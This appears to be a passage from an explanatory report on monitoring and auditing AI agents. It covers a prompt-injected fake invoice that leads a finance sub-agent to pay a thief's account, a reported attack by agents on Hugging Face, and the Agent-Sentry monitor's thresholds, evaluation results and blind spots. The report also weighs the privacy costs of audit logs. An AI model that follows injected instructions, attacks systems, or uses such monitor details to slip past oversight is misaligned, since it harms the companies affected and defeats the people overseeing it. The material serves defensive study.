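The monitor is therefore much better at detecting vague requests than at catching other errors. The increase in stopped aligned runs was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's plan, so if the agent has misunderstood the whole task, an action that fits its mistaken plan can pass.

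The thief's account would probably pass the second check, because 9032 came from an earlier tool result. That check establishes only that a value has a source, not that the source is trustworthy. The third check might stop the payment if the old account number were also in the context, since the agent would then have two accounts to choose from.

### What the agent was trying to do

The payment is consistent with several aims. The sub-agent may have treated the email as an instruction, or it may have meant to pay the real supplier and copied the wrong number. Its written reasoning might favour one explanation, but the model also generated that text, which may not describe what caused the action.

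*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and a contractor counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they said only what the motive "seemed" to be.

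Some evidence about an agent's aim has to come from outside the record. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigations of agent misbehaviour to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Researchers would have to put the agent in those circumstances to answer the first question, and would need access to its training to answer the second.

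### Whether past behaviour limits future behaviour

A company that can't establish an agent's aims can still check whether its actions look normal. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026), a preprint, describes a monitor that learns what is normal from earlier runs. For each value in a tool call, the monitor records where it came from and whether the agent copied, derived or invented it. A classifier uses 17 features of this history, such as which tools came before and what share of the values came from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. The monitor allows calls with a probability below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above. Calls in between pass if their sensitive values appear on a list from earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources; otherwise, a language model decides whether to allow them.

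The researchers generated new tasks for seven agents and collected 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They also tested Agent-Sentry on the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn and built a second version that uses handwritten tests instead of the learned classifier.

| Version and test | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, held-out runs from the generated tasks | 96.4% | 96.8% |
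| Learned classifier, original tasks it hadn't learned from | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Handwritten tests, original tasks they weren't fitted to | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Handwritten tests, original tasks they were fitted to | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The preprint's headline figures, in the last row, come from testing Agent-Sentry on the same runs it learned from, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the learned classifier stopped more than a third of harmless runs, partly because users in those tasks left more of the details to outside documents. Rewording the attacks made little difference, and the share blocked stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% for three styles of injection. The tests replayed saved runs, so they don't show whether an agent could finish its work after a refusal.

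Agent-Sentry is weakest on cases close to the invoice task. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it won't reliably stop a fake invoice that matches a real one except for the attacker's account number, because the sequence of actions is normal, the user did ask for the payment, and account numbers on real invoices also come from outside. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's model to report where each value came from. It compares some of these reports with the source text, but an attacker who misleads the model may still corrupt them.

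An agent's past behaviour is a reasonable guide to its future behaviour only while the agent and its circumstances stay much the same. A record of 500 correctly paid invoices is good evidence of how the finance sub-agent will handle the next ordinary invoice. If none of the 500 was fake, the record is poor evidence of how it will handle the first convincing fake. The record is also poor evidence of what the sub-agent will do after the company replaces the underlying model. An agent that behaved badly only under some rare condition would have a clean record until that condition occurred.

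A monitor that blocks unfamiliar actions limits what the agent can do next, even if the agent changes. The blocking itself creates this limit, and it doesn't stop an attack that resembles the agent's usual work.

### The privacy cost of a full record

The more an auditor wants to establish, the more private material the log has to contain. To rerun Friday's extraction, the auditor needs the full text of the suppliers' emails. Kernel traces can reveal still more. King and colleagues recorded complete command lines and file paths, and people sometimes put passwords in commands. A log of the whole task also combines data that the company had kept apart, so somebody who breaks into it may learn more than any single agent was allowed to access. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem.

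A company can reduce this cost by keeping the hash chain separate from the content. The chain holds a hash of each email, while the email itself stays in a store with tighter access and a shorter retention period. Du and colleagues divide their billing records in a similar way. For short values a plain hash isn't enough. Somebody who knows that a log entry contains the last four digits of an account can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The software therefore has to add a long random value $r$ to the private value $v$ and store

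$$c = H(r, v)$$

in the chain. If the company later deletes both $r$ and $v$, nobody can practically recover the account number from $c$, and the chain still verifies. But the auditor can then establish only that nobody has changed the entry. Finding out whether the email influenced the payment would require the text that the company has deleted.

For detection alone, a company may be able to keep much less. The simpler detectors in King and colleagues' study used no file names, only 86 numbers per session, such as the number of different files and network addresses involved. A company could keep those numbers for a year and the full traces for a month. An auditor who found an unusual session after that month would know when it happened but would no longer have the traces to explain it.
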